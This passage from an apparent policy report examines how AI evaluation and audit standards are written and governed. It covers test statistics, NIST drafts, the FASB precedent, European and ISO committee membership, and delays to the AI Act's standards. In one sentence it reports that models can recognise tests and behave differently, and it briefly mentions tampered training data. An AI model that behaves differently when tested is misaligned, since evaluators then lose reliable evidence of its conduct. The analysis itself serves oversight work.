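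Better statistics can account for the repeated prompts. NIST's AI 800-3, published in February 2026, recommends analyzing results with generalized linear mixed models, which can separate variation between test questions from variation between runs. NIST tried the method on 22 advanced models and three common benchmarks, and in many cases it quantified uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. A standard could require this kind of analysis, but no statistical model can correct for test prompts that don't reflect how attackers behave.

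Elicitation also reduces the number of questions available for the final test. The International Network advises evaluators to tune their prompts on one part of the test set and report results only on questions they have not seen. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the questions for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final test, though it says the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. With a set of 300 questions, that would leave 60 to 90 for the final test. Finding no failures on those would support a ceiling of only 3 to 5 percent on the failure rate. If a standard setter writes its rules on sample size and elicitation separately, following one may prevent evaluators from meeting the other.

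A standard setter also has to account for this uncertainty when it sets a fixed pass mark. Under the Chinese standard, a model can wrongly answer 25 of 500 forbidden questions and pass. If the questions are a random sample of the forbidden requests that matter, the model's true failure rate could still be about 7 percent. The standard setter has to say whether the 5 percent limit applies to the observed failure rate or to the highest true rate that is plausible given that result. The second choice would make the test considerably stricter, even with the published limit still at 5 percent.

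### Management standards and result standards

Much of what standards bodies have written about AI so far covers how a company manages its work. ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 are both of this type, so a company with weak tests and excellent records could do well in an audit against either.

A result standard specifies how to measure something so that outsiders can compare the results across companies. It may also set a pass mark. FASB's standards, for example, specify how companies calculate profit, but investors decide how much profit is enough. The FASB arrangement, which is the one people most often propose copying for AI, therefore delegates only the rules for measurement.

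| Text | Company's management | How to measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| FASB accounting standards | No | Yes, in detail | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | Left to the company | Company sets its own objectives |
| EN 18286 | Yes | Provider designs its own tests | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | General requirements for rigor and elicitation | Company sets its own criteria |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | No | Recommended practices for benchmarks | None |

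The pending European standards on accuracy and robustness may add measured results, and SC 42 deals with testing in a separate series, ISO/IEC 42119.

NIST has come closest to describing how to test an advanced model. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026. The draft is voluntary, like NIST's other guidance, and covers automated benchmarks, in which software gives the model a set of tasks and grades the output. It advises evaluators to first define what they want to learn and choose benchmarks that suit that purpose, then design and run the test, track the results and look for bugs. The last part covers statistics, sharing details and data, and limiting claims to what the evidence supports.

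The International Network's guidance, published in July, builds on NIST's draft and is more specific about elicitation. Evaluators should record the model version, the company hosting it, the reasoning effort, whether safeguards were on, and every change they made to the prompts. They should keep full logs, not just average scores. These details matter because models served under the same name by two hosts can have materially different capabilities. A model's answers can also vary between runs, even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

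A private body could turn most of this into a binding standard fairly easily, because an inspector can check whether the evaluator kept logs, separated the tuning questions from the final ones and reported a margin of error. But the International Network's guidance excludes several kinds of test that a regulator would want for the toxin case: attempts to break safeguards, tests of AI agents that carry out long tasks, assessments that need subject experts, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. It also doesn't cover how to interpret the results, so the part that is ready to delegate is useful but fairly narrow.

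NIST has begun to fill one of the gaps with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft it opened for comment on November 24, with a deadline of February 22, 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term that NIST now uses in its AI publications.) Uplift is closer than a benchmark score to what a regulator cares about, because it measures the difference the model makes to a person. But uplift is expensive to measure. The studies need human participants, so their samples will often be small, and they can't be rerun overnight like a benchmark.

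Another NIST document, the August draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), offers organizations a four-stage method for designing assessments to suit their own goals, rather than a fixed test. That makes sense for a hospital and a bank with different needs. As a basis for regulation, it has the same weakness as ISO/IEC 42001, because each company would decide what to measure.

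### Why a careful test can still mislead

An evaluator can follow every recommended step and still measure the wrong thing. The main problem is validity, meaning whether a score reflects the ability the test is meant to measure and whether the finding holds outside the test. The EU's code addresses this by requiring rigor in general terms. For example, evaluators can support a claim of external validity by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. This documentation helps readers judge the evidence, but it does not establish how large a difference is too large.

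Average scores can also hide poor reliability, which matters for safety. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on a study of 14 advanced models across more than 500 benchmark runs. The researchers ran each task five times and found that an AI agent often produced different outcomes on the same task under the same conditions. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Newer models may have narrowed that gap, but a standard would still need to require repeated runs to check whether they have.

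The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat reliability as a goal of evaluation in its own right and to have evaluators report how severe failures are. They are mostly concerned with agents that people depend on, where inconsistency is a defect. Inconsistency is only limited reassurance about a dangerous capability, because a model that gives a correct dangerous answer one time in ten is still a serious problem if the user can tell which answer is correct. The standard must therefore specify whether a model is scored on its average attempt or the best of several, and the right choice depends on the risk.

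Benchmarks become less useful as models improve, because they can't distinguish between leading models that all score near the top. When a benchmark tests for a dangerous capability, a high score on easy questions cannot show whether a model is dangerous, so the developer needs a harder test just when the answer matters most.

A model may also have seen the test questions in its training data. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation program, which Kelley (2026) reported in July in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, uses test data that developers have not seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the program will start with models that process both images and text. The approach is sound, but if an evaluator sends the questions to a model on the developer's own servers, the developer may be able to record them, so the standard also needs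 a rule for this case.

Models can sometimes recognize that they are being tested and behave differently, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of good behavior in use.

Legal recognition would probably make some of these problems worse. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that NIST has warned that optimizing a system for a particular benchmark may reveal little about its real-world performance. A company has only a moderate incentive to train toward a voluntary benchmark, but a much stronger one if it must pass to sell its product. A standard setter should expect its tests to become less informative after recognition and should keep some in reserve.

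### How firm is accounting?

It would be unfair to expect more precision from AI evaluation than from accounting. A company's annual profit depends partly on convention. If a firm buys a machine for $10 million and spreads the cost evenly over five years, its yearly expense is $2 million, but over ten years it is $1 million. The machine's likely life is a factual matter, at least roughly, but spreading the cost evenly is a choice, and other methods would be defensible. Accounts are still useful because companies follow common rules that investors know.

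AI evaluation could benefit from such conventions. If every evaluator used the same elicitation budget and counted attempts the same way, a regulator could compare two models, or follow one developer's models over time, without settling exactly how a score relates to harm. This is a good argument for starting to standardize before the science is complete.

The comparison with accounting works less well when a regulator wants to know whether a model is safe. Accountants can define profit by convention, but whether a model helps someone make a toxin is a question of fact that no committee can settle by agreement. Accounting errors also tend to surface eventually, when a company runs out of cash. Tests for rare catastrophes get very little such feedback, so a poor convention could go unnoticed for years. An AI standard setter can borrow FASB's method for making results comparable, but it needs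 separate research to learn whether the results mean what people think they mean.

### A board instead of a fixed text

Some researchers conclude that governments should focus less on a standard's text than on who updates it. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that creating fixed auditing standards is harmful because it produces many inconsistent documents that soon go out of date. The paper proposes a standing board with a mandate to develop and update audit methods, and cites FASB as one of several precedents.

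A model's risks can change even if the model does not. Early text models seemed unable to carry out projects with many steps. Then in 2023 developers released AutoGPT, a program that linked several instances of a model to pursue a plan. Nobody had tested the underlying model for that use. Similarly, a model that poses no biological risk today might pose one later, when better biological design software becomes available. A standard that tests the model alone on the day of release would miss both changes.

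Manheim and colleagues also want auditors to examine how a company builds a model, since some faults, such as tampered training data, leave no visible trace in the finished product. They suggest that developers state before training what they expect a model to be able to do, so that auditors can compare the prediction with later test results. A model that greatly exceeded the prediction would be a warning sign even if it passed every test. This is a better use of process auditing than checking whether a policy exists, because the company must commit to a claim that can turn out wrong.

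The argument against fixed standards goes too far in one respect. A board still has to publish a text, and companies need to know which version currently applies. If the board changes its tests too often, nobody can compare this year's models with last year's. A broad mandate to audit safety culture could also lead back to a management standard that does little to test how a model behaves. The stronger point is that a regulator should choose a standard setter for its ability to revise its work. The SEC's standing recognition of FASB suits such a body better than the EU's procedure of recognizing each text separately.

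A board would also need a way to state how much confidence an audit deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for advanced AI in general. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors have more access to non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company.

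AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, either technically or organizationally. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues want developers and auditors to run early pilots so that the necessary methods are ready when governments need them. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and stand to gain from a larger market for audits. Their admission that half of the scale is not yet feasible makes the proposal more credible, though, because it limits what auditors can sell today.

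With these levels, a legislature could require AAL-2 for the most capable models and leave a private board to specify the access and checks that AAL-2 involves. The label would need careful explanation because it describes the strength of the audit, not the safety of the model. A company could advertise that it had completed an AAL-2 audit even if the audit found that its model was dangerous. Brundage and colleagues would also attach conditions to each finding, so that it lapses automatically when a key assumption no longer holds, for example after the developer changes the model.

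## Who drafts and who votes

Developers will care who sits on a board that specifies how much access an auditor gets or how many attempts a test includes, because these choices cost them money. FASB requires its members to leave their previous jobs before they join. The European and international AI committees instead rely on volunteers, most of whom keep their jobs, and many of their employers will have to follow the finished standard.

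### FASB and the board it replaced

FASB has seven full-time, salaried members. The trustees of its parent foundation appoint them for five-year terms, renewable once. Most have come from audit firms, companies that prepare accounts, investment firms or universities. New members must cut all ties with previous employers. This removes current interests but not the outlook of a former career, and researchers have looked for signs of that outlook in members' votes.

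For a major standard, the board's staff study the problem, and the board publishes a full proposed text with its reasons and invites written comments. It then discusses the comments in open meetings and votes. A standard needs four of the seven votes to pass. The published standard names the members who voted against it and gives their reasons, so an investor who suspects a member of protecting an industry can look up that member's record.

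FASB needed five votes to adopt a standard when it began, four from 1977, five again from 1991, and four since 2002. Under a five-vote rule, three of the seven members can block a standard. Most new accounting rules impose costs on companies, so a high threshold tends to help companies that like the existing rules, and corporate executives lobbied for the return to five votes.

FASB's predecessor, the Accounting Principles Board, was a board of part-time practitioners that the American accounting profession's national association ran from 1959 to 1973. Its members, eighteen in its last years, were unpaid and kept their jobs, many of them at large audit firms whose clients had strong views on the rules. The board needed a two-thirds majority to issue an opinion.

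A dispute over mergers showed how this could go wrong. A method called pooling of interests let a company that took over another record the acquired assets at their old book values instead of the price it had paid, which usually made later profits look higher. The board proposed to allow pooling only between companies of roughly similar size, but dropped the size limit when it could not find enough votes. The weakened opinion passed in August 1970 with twelve of eighteen votes, the minimum required.

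In 1971, the association asked a study group under Francis Wheat, a former SEC commissioner, to review the system. The group recommended a small full-time board under a separate foundation, and FASB started work in July 1973. Its members had enough time for the job and were no longer suspected of voting for their clients. The EU's AI committee, JTC 21, is more like the board that FASB replaced than like FASB.

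### The international accounting board

International accounting went through the same change almost thirty years later. National accountancy bodies had founded the International Accounting Standards Committee in 1973 and appointed most of its part-time board. This arrangement became a problem in the 1990s, when securities regulators considered accepting the committee's standards from foreign companies. The SEC wanted an independent board of experts, while the European Commission preferred one that represented countries and interests.

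The SEC got most of what it wanted. The new International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) took over in April 2001, with fourteen members, twelve of them full time. The trustees of a foundation now appointed the board instead of the accountancy bodies, and they chose members mainly for technical expertise. A standard needed eight votes to pass.

Independence from the profession led to a different complaint, that the foundation's trustees chose their own successors and answered to no public authority, even though the EU had required its listed companies to use international standards since 2005. In 2009, the foundation accepted a Monitoring Board, whose first members included the SEC, the European Commission, Japan's financial regulator and the international organization of securities regulators. The Monitoring Board approves trustee appointments and reviews the trustees' work. It can refer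 an issue to the IASB but cannot write or veto a standard.

An AI standard setter could face the same two problems in the same order. After cutting its ties to developers, it would still have to settle who appoints the trustees who appoint its board. If the trustees choose their own successors, a like-minded group could control the body for decades without any company bribing or pressuring them.

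### National delegations in JTC 21 and SC 42

An expert joins JTC 21 through a national standards body, such as Germany's DIN or France's AFNOR. The body usually charges a membership fee, and the expert or their employer also covers travel and time. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) explains that a company with offices in several EU countries can join the national body in each. The group, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standard setting.

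JTC 21 drafts its texts in five working groups, which decide by consensus rather than formal vote. Their members speak for themselves or their employers. One experienced participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had raised their hands together and voiced very similar opinions, and turned out to share a line manager. A working group that counted people or countries would mistake this for broad agreement.

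National delegations make the strategic decisions and vote on the drafts. Each follows the position agreed by a "mirror committee" in its own country, so a company that wants to influence the vote has to persuade that committee first. Final votes are weighted by population, as CEN/TC 278's *How we work* describes for a committee on transport systems. Under the general rule of CEN and CENELEC, a standard passes if at least 55 percent of the voting national bodies are in favor and those in favor represent at least 65 percent of the population of the voting countries.

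CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* sets separate criteria for standards that the Commission requests, because a 2022 EU regulation reserves the main decisions on them for national standards bodies. The regulation stops companies from voting directly, but it does not change who sits on the national mirror committees. The general voting rule includes a population test, which gives some of those committees far more influence than others. Germany, France and Italy have almost half of the EU's population, so if only EU countries voted under that rule, those three could block a text that all the others supported.

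Civil society groups can attend but cannot vote. EU law recognizes four such organizations, which represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers. CEN-CENELEC's *Training for newly appointed TB Officers* (2024) describes their status as a "right of opinion" with a presence at each step. They can still have real influence over the drafting. Small Business Standards leads the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a group on inclusiveness.

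SC 42 also works through national bodies, but each country has one vote regardless of its size. Under ISO rules, a draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If 40 countries voted, 11 noes would stop a draft even if the other 29 approved. This rule protects countries from standards they strongly oppose. It also encourages drafters to replace a contested requirement with a recommendation, which fewer countries will vote against.

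### NIST and the EU Code of Practice

NIST staff write a draft, publish it for comment and decide what to change without holding a vote. For the AI Risk Management Framework, they received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organizations. A company can try to persuade NIST but cannot block the text. The agency is more exposed to pressure from its own government. In July 2025, the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

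In March 2025, NIST announced a pilot project in which its staff collect ideas from anyone interested and write a "zero draft", a preliminary text that NIST offers to a private standards body as a starting point. The private body can rewrite the text, and it holds the vote. One of the first topics was the testing and evaluation of AI systems, for which NIST published an outline that July.

Supplying the first draft of a standard is a considerable advantage. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in European AI standard setting for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the work often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. Companies that already have an internal policy can submit it, and everyone else then works from their text. A zero draft from a public agency would give the committee a different starting point, and would cost much less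 than paying independent experts to attend every meeting for three years.

To draft the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the European Commission's AI Office appointed thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics and policy researchers, to lead four working groups. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures against systemic risk. Almost 1,000 organizations and individuals took an interest in the process, and participants commented on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The chairs decided what went into the text, and participants did not vote on it.

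Model developers had one privilege, a series of separate workshops with the chairs. The chairs wrote the drafts throughout, so Corporate Europe Observatory's prediction during the drafting, in January 2025, that developers would do most of the work seems too strong. But developers could explain their objections in private meetings, while most other participants relied on written comments and larger sessions. If a standard setter needs confidential meetings to discuss a company's unreleased models, it could at least publish who attended and what they asked for.

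The code's method is closer to FASB's than JTC 21's is, because people without a stake in the outcome made the drafting decisions. But it lacks FASB's permanence. The chairs had other careers and took on the work for less than a year, so the method provides little evidence of whether such people would maintain a test for ten years.

| | Who writes | Who chooses the writers | How the text passes |
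|---|---|---|---|
| FASB | Full-time board and its staff | Trustees of its foundation | Four of seven members |
| IASB in 2001 | Mostly full-time board and its staff | Trustees of its foundation | Eight of fourteen members |
| JTC 21 | Volunteers in working groups | National standards bodies | Weighted vote of national bodies |
| SC 42 | Volunteers in working groups | National standards bodies | Two-thirds of participating countries, with no more than a quarter of all votes against |
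| NIST | Agency staff | The agency | Agency decision after public comment |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent chairs and vice-chairs | The Commission's AI Office | Chairs' decision, then an assessment by the Commission and member states |

### Counting the people in the room

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and the committee's secretariat did not answer a request for one. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, and added others identified as members in colleagues' posts or conference profiles. It found 143 people. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 percent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

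Nearly a quarter of the corporate members worked for US companies. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each, while most European companies had only one. Some national bodies publish lists that show a similar pattern. The corporate shares below come from *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025), and the rest come from Corporate Europe Observatory.

| AI committee | People counted | Corporate interests | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
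|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| France | Not given | 56% | 18% | 4% |
| UK | 89 | 50% | About 20% | 2% |
| Netherlands | 52 | 58% | Not given | Not given |

The JTC 21 count relies on what people say about themselves online, and the researchers could not confirm every name. This biases the count toward consultants, who can win clients by advertising a seat on the committee, whereas civil servants gain little from it. The researchers saw no reason to expect such a bias. The sample is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were 200 members and every missing member came from outside industry and consulting, the corporate share would fall to 39 percent.

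In that response, the Commission accepted that industry supplied the majority and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. But it later told the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire that JTC 21 had sent its members in March 2025. Only participants can access the results, so outsiders cannot check how many people answered or what counted as independent.

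Both claims could be true of the same committee. In the LinkedIn sample, only 38 percent worked directly for a company. If the consultants called themselves independents in the questionnaire, industry would drop from a majority to a minority with no change in membership. Consultants do not have to disclose their clients, and some participants believe that large companies pay consultants to speak in countries where the companies have no office. Requiring consultants to name their clients would do more to settle the dispute than another survey.

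In a statement attached to the Commission's reply, CEN and CENELEC defended the openness of their process but did not address the numbers. They pointed out that anyone can comment on a draft through a national body during the public enquiry, and cited extra efforts for AI, including a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Their rules restrict working documents to the organizations that cooperate in the work.

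Even an accurate membership list would be a poor guide to influence. An official on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) reports that experts from nonprofits, small firms and universities who get a seat struggle to keep contributing. Civil society groups still attend meetings. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists consumer, trade union, equality and children's rights groups among about 200 participants at JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen that November.

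Less is known about SC 42. The most recent count Corporate Europe Observatory found for ISO as a whole dates from 2004, when industry and consultants made up half the participants and nongovernmental organizations 3 percent. In early 2025, a vice president at Huawei chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. People who attended both committees described SC 42 as much less diverse than JTC 21.

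### A fight that the larger companies lost

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 gives some idea of how companies can influence standards by sending many participants. According to a participant in both SC 42 and JTC 21, large US technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt the international standard as the quality management system for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard in SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for the topic.

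The main problem was that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risk to the organization, while the AI Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and rights. Under the ISO definition of risk, a company could weigh harm to the public against its own lost opportunities and profit. The participant said that nobody in SC 42 had challenged this definition until JTC 21 looked at it as a matter of regulation.

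The Commission judged the standard the companies preferred unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead. Critics inside the committee therefore had the support of an outside authority, which national delegates at ISO did not. The episode suggests that a committee full of industry experts can produce a text its members did not want if the regulator is prepared to refuse the one they prefer. It is only one case, however, and a regulator can spot a mismatch between two written definitions much more easily than a test whose prompts are slightly too easy.

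### The Ombudsman's decision

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their clients, open the committee's minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It based the complaint on the *James Elliott* judgment, arguing that people who write part of EU law should follow the EU's transparency rules.

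The European Commission replied that a draft does not become part of EU law until the Official Journal cites it, so the public has no special right to see minutes or early versions. It also said that it did not hold information on the affiliations of experts on the committee it oversees. The committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

The complaint also proposed adopting the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission rejected the proposal because it would exclude every company that provides AI systems. But disclosure does not require exclusion, since a committee could let a Microsoft employee take part and still publish that the person works for Microsoft.

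The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on November 25, 2026 and found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of their texts before approving them (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Commission had told her that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21 and that about a dozen officials had examined all the draft standards in February 2025.

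Two days later, the European Ombudsman announced a request for more openness, with a series of suggestions. The suggestions do not bind the Commission, but it issues the standardisation requests and could write disclosure duties into the next one. It already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have involved small firms and civil society.

### Who prevails

*The New Global Rulers* (2011), by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, uses surveys of companies in the United States and Europe to study influence in international standard setting. They found that the companies that prevailed heard about proposals early and could present a united position through a well-organized national system, and that money and technical skill alone were not enough.

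European companies had the advantage in ISO and IEC because each European country has a central standards body that informs companies about international work and represents their position there. The US has hundreds of competing private standards organizations, so American companies often learned of an international proposal after others had shaped it. In accounting, American companies had the advantage because FASB was a single strong body that resembled the IASB. Continental Europe had nothing that matched the IASB as well.

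Büthe and Mattli's surveys predate AI standards, and the politics have since changed. A US technology company with offices across Europe can now join several mirror committees, learn about proposals as early as any German manufacturer, and coordinate its position internally. Shrishak described the approach as sending the best people to Germany and France and then echoing their view everywhere. The advantage may have shifted from well-organized countries to well-organized companies.

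If early information matters this much, a public comment period does little to correct for an unbalanced committee. By the time the committee publishes a draft, it has settled the draft's scope, definitions and structure, and commenters mostly argue over wording. An AI standard setter that wants outside researchers to substantially influence a standard should pay some of them to help write the first version.

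### Expertise without a vote

The Commission's argument for industry expertise would be stronger for frontier models, because few people outside the leading developers have trained or tried to control one. A board without members who have that experience might write a test that looks rigorous but any competent developer could pass without making its model safer.

JTC 21 is weak evidence for the argument, though. Its members come largely from industry, yet ETUC reported that Commission officials at the Copenhagen meeting blamed the committee's delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) finds that SC 42's members mostly lack deep technical knowledge of AI compared with the government institutes that test advanced models. Admitting developers does not ensure expertise, because a company may send a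 standards specialist who knows the committee's procedures well but has never run a dangerous capability test.

FASB separates giving advice from voting. Its seven voting members have no outside employer to please, but they draw on industry knowledge in several ways. Companies and auditors send comments, sit on advisory groups and help test proposals. Audit firms lend the board experienced staff for about two years at a time. A separate task force, which includes practicing auditors and company accountants, answers narrow questions, but its answers take effect only if the board ratifies them.

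An AI board would find this harder to copy. Much of what a developer's former employee knows about models goes out of date within a year or two, so a member serving ten years could be judging tests for systems unlike any they had worked on. Shorter terms would keep the board's knowledge current, but a member who expects to return to a developer soon has a reason not to offend it. Many researchers also own shares in their employer, and they would still have a conflict of interest if they left the job but kept the shares.

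A workable compromise is to let current developers advise and draft while an independent board decides. For the toxin test, a panel that included developers' specialists could propose the tasks and the elicitation budget. The board would publish the panel's draft along with each member's employer and shareholdings, ask government testers to try the draft on several models, and then vote on it by simple majority. Developers could still steer the panel toward an easy test, so the board would need technical staff who could build a harder one and compare the results.

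## How long standards take and how they are kept current

For standards with legal force, the record does not support the argument, often made by supporters of delegation, that a private committee can write technical rules faster than a legislature. EN 18286 took 38 months from the Commission's request to publication, while the AI Act took 39 months from proposal to publication. Both private bodies and public agencies can be quick when a text is narrow or voluntary.

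### From proposal to published text

ISO puts each new project on an 18-, 24- or 36-month track, which starts when members approve the proposal. On the longest track, a committee has about two years to produce a full draft. The third year covers translation, a three-month ballot of the national bodies, revisions and publication. *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training course from Norway's standards body, Standard Norge, gives nine months as the shortest route, for projects that go straight to the ballot. These are targets, and ISO/IEC (2026) expects committee secretariats to propose cancelling projects that far exceed them.

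A European harmonised standard has two extra steps, the Commission's request at the start and its review at the end, but the process can move faster than it has for AI. The Commission requested standards under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products, in February 2025. The first was published 21 months later, on November 18, 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. But that standard sets out general principles, and most of the detailed requirements for particular products are still to come.

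FASB's major standards take longer still. Before the 2008 financial crisis, US banks set money aside for a bad loan only once a loss was probable, so their reserves were low when borrowers began to default. FASB and the IASB began working on the problem together in December 2008. FASB published a first proposal in May 2010 and a revised joint approach in January 2011. It then dropped the joint effort, proposed its own model in December 2012 and issued the final standard in June 2016. The standard requires banks to record the losses they expect over a loan's whole life as soon as they make the loan.

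Larger listed companies had to apply the credit-loss standard from January 2020, eleven years after the project began, and smaller ones from 2023. FASB's standards on revenue and leases also took about a decade each to write. The wait after 2016 was partly deliberate, because banks needed time to collect data and build models. An AI evaluation standard could take effect sooner, since an evaluator can usually run a new test without years of historical records.

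NIST is much quicker with guidance. It asked the public for ideas on its AI Risk Management Framework in July 2021, released two drafts in 2022 and published the final version in January 2023. Its profile for generative AI, which applies the framework to systems such as chatbots, took nine months. But when NIST sets exact requirements, it can be as slow as FASB. It invited proposals for encryption that could withstand quantum computers in December 2016 and published the first final standards in August 2024. Those standards specify algorithms, and a hidden flaw in one could expose government data for years.

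| Text | Work began | Publication | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC standard on the longest track | Approval of the project | Varies | 36 months (target) |
| EN 18286 | May 2023 | July 2026 | 38 months |
| First standard for the Cyber Resilience Act | February 2025 | November 2026 | 21 months |
| FASB credit loss standard | December 2008 | June 2016 | 7½ years |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | July 2021 | January 2023 | 18 months |
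| NIST generative AI profile | October 2023 | July 2024 | 9 months |
| NIST quantum-resistant encryption | December 2016 | August 2024 | Over 7½ years |

Official start dates are not strictly comparable, because some bodies do a lot of preparation beforehand, but the differences in duration are large. Texts that companies can adapt to their own circumstances came out in months, while those that prescribe exact methods took most of a decade. These differences do not match whether the body is public or private.

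### The AI Act's missing standards

The Commission's request of May 2023 gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025 to deliver the standards. This was ambitious, since JTC 21 had to start before the act was final. JTC 21 also added to its work in 2024 by declining to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported. The extra work was probably worthwhile, because the ISO definition of risk fitted the act poorly.

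The standards were due in April 2025, but that month Euronews (2025) reported that the work would run into 2026. The Commission revised its request in June 2025. European Parliament Research gives the new deadline as August 2025, while the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a CEN-CENELEC presentation, gives August 2026. Most of the standards missed both dates.

According to the presentation, the delay was due to the technical complexity of the work, the time it takes to build consensus, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. The last cause complicates efforts to open the committees to more people. Newcomers from civil society or universities make a committee more representative, but training them and hearing their views takes time.

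CEN and CENELEC first responded on September 30, 2025, when their technical boards stopped registering new AI projects that the Commission had not requested. In mid-October, they adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures. JTC 21 was to set up a small group of its active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The full working groups would then give final comments. If a draft won enough support in the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual formal vote and would address any comments from the enquiry in the next version.

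MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several of the key people involved opposed the move. They had grounds for concern, because the most active experts tend to be those whose employers can pay for their time, and a drafting group that draws on them will probably give industry more weight. Skipping the vote also means that a standard could gain legal force while the committee still has known defects to fix.

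EN 18286 shows the risk of the shortcut. When the public enquiry closed in January 2026, too few countries had supported the draft, and they represented too small a share of the population, according to ETUC. National bodies had submitted 1,288 comments. JTC 21 scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to work through the disputed ones, and the revised text passed a formal vote in June. If a few more countries had supported the first draft, CEN and CENELEC could have published it with all those comments unresolved. The extra round took less than five months, a small part of the total time.

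In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems until standards and other support were available. This would have given JTC 21 some control over when those duties took effect, and a company that disliked the law would have had a reason to prolong the committee's debates.

The EU's legislators replaced the link to readiness with fixed dates in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, dated July 8, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Those for AI inside products already covered by their own safety laws, such as machinery, moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

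Fixed dates remove most of the incentive to stall, though companies have now seen that late standards can postpone a law. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. She mainly objects that the act demands too much of high-risk systems, a problem that better standards would not solve. But she is right that moving the date does not get the standards written. If they are late again, companies will have to meet the act's requirements without a presumption of conformity, unless the Commission issues common specifications instead.

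The amendment also weakens the argument that private committees adapt faster than legislatures. It took eight months from proposal to publication, and in that time JTC 21 finished one of the standards the Commission had requested.

| Subject | Standard or draft | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Finished |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development; draft reached the Commission in December 2025 |
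| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229 | In development; draft reached the Commission in early 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Originally part 2 of prEN 18229 | In development; due to reach the Commission in early 2026 |
| Data quality and bias | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development; the Commission asked for major changes in 2025 |
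| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

The draft on accuracy and robustness matters most for testing, but its progress is hard to follow. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July list of major standards from Luxembourg's standards body, lists separate parts of prEN 18229 on logging, transparency and human oversight, but none on accuracy. The committee may have moved that work to another document. By July, the committee had also published a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, a subject outside the ten areas in the Commission's request.

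Standards for general-purpose models are further behind. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any. If it requested them in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the first standard would appear in March 2030.

### Commercial conflict and delay

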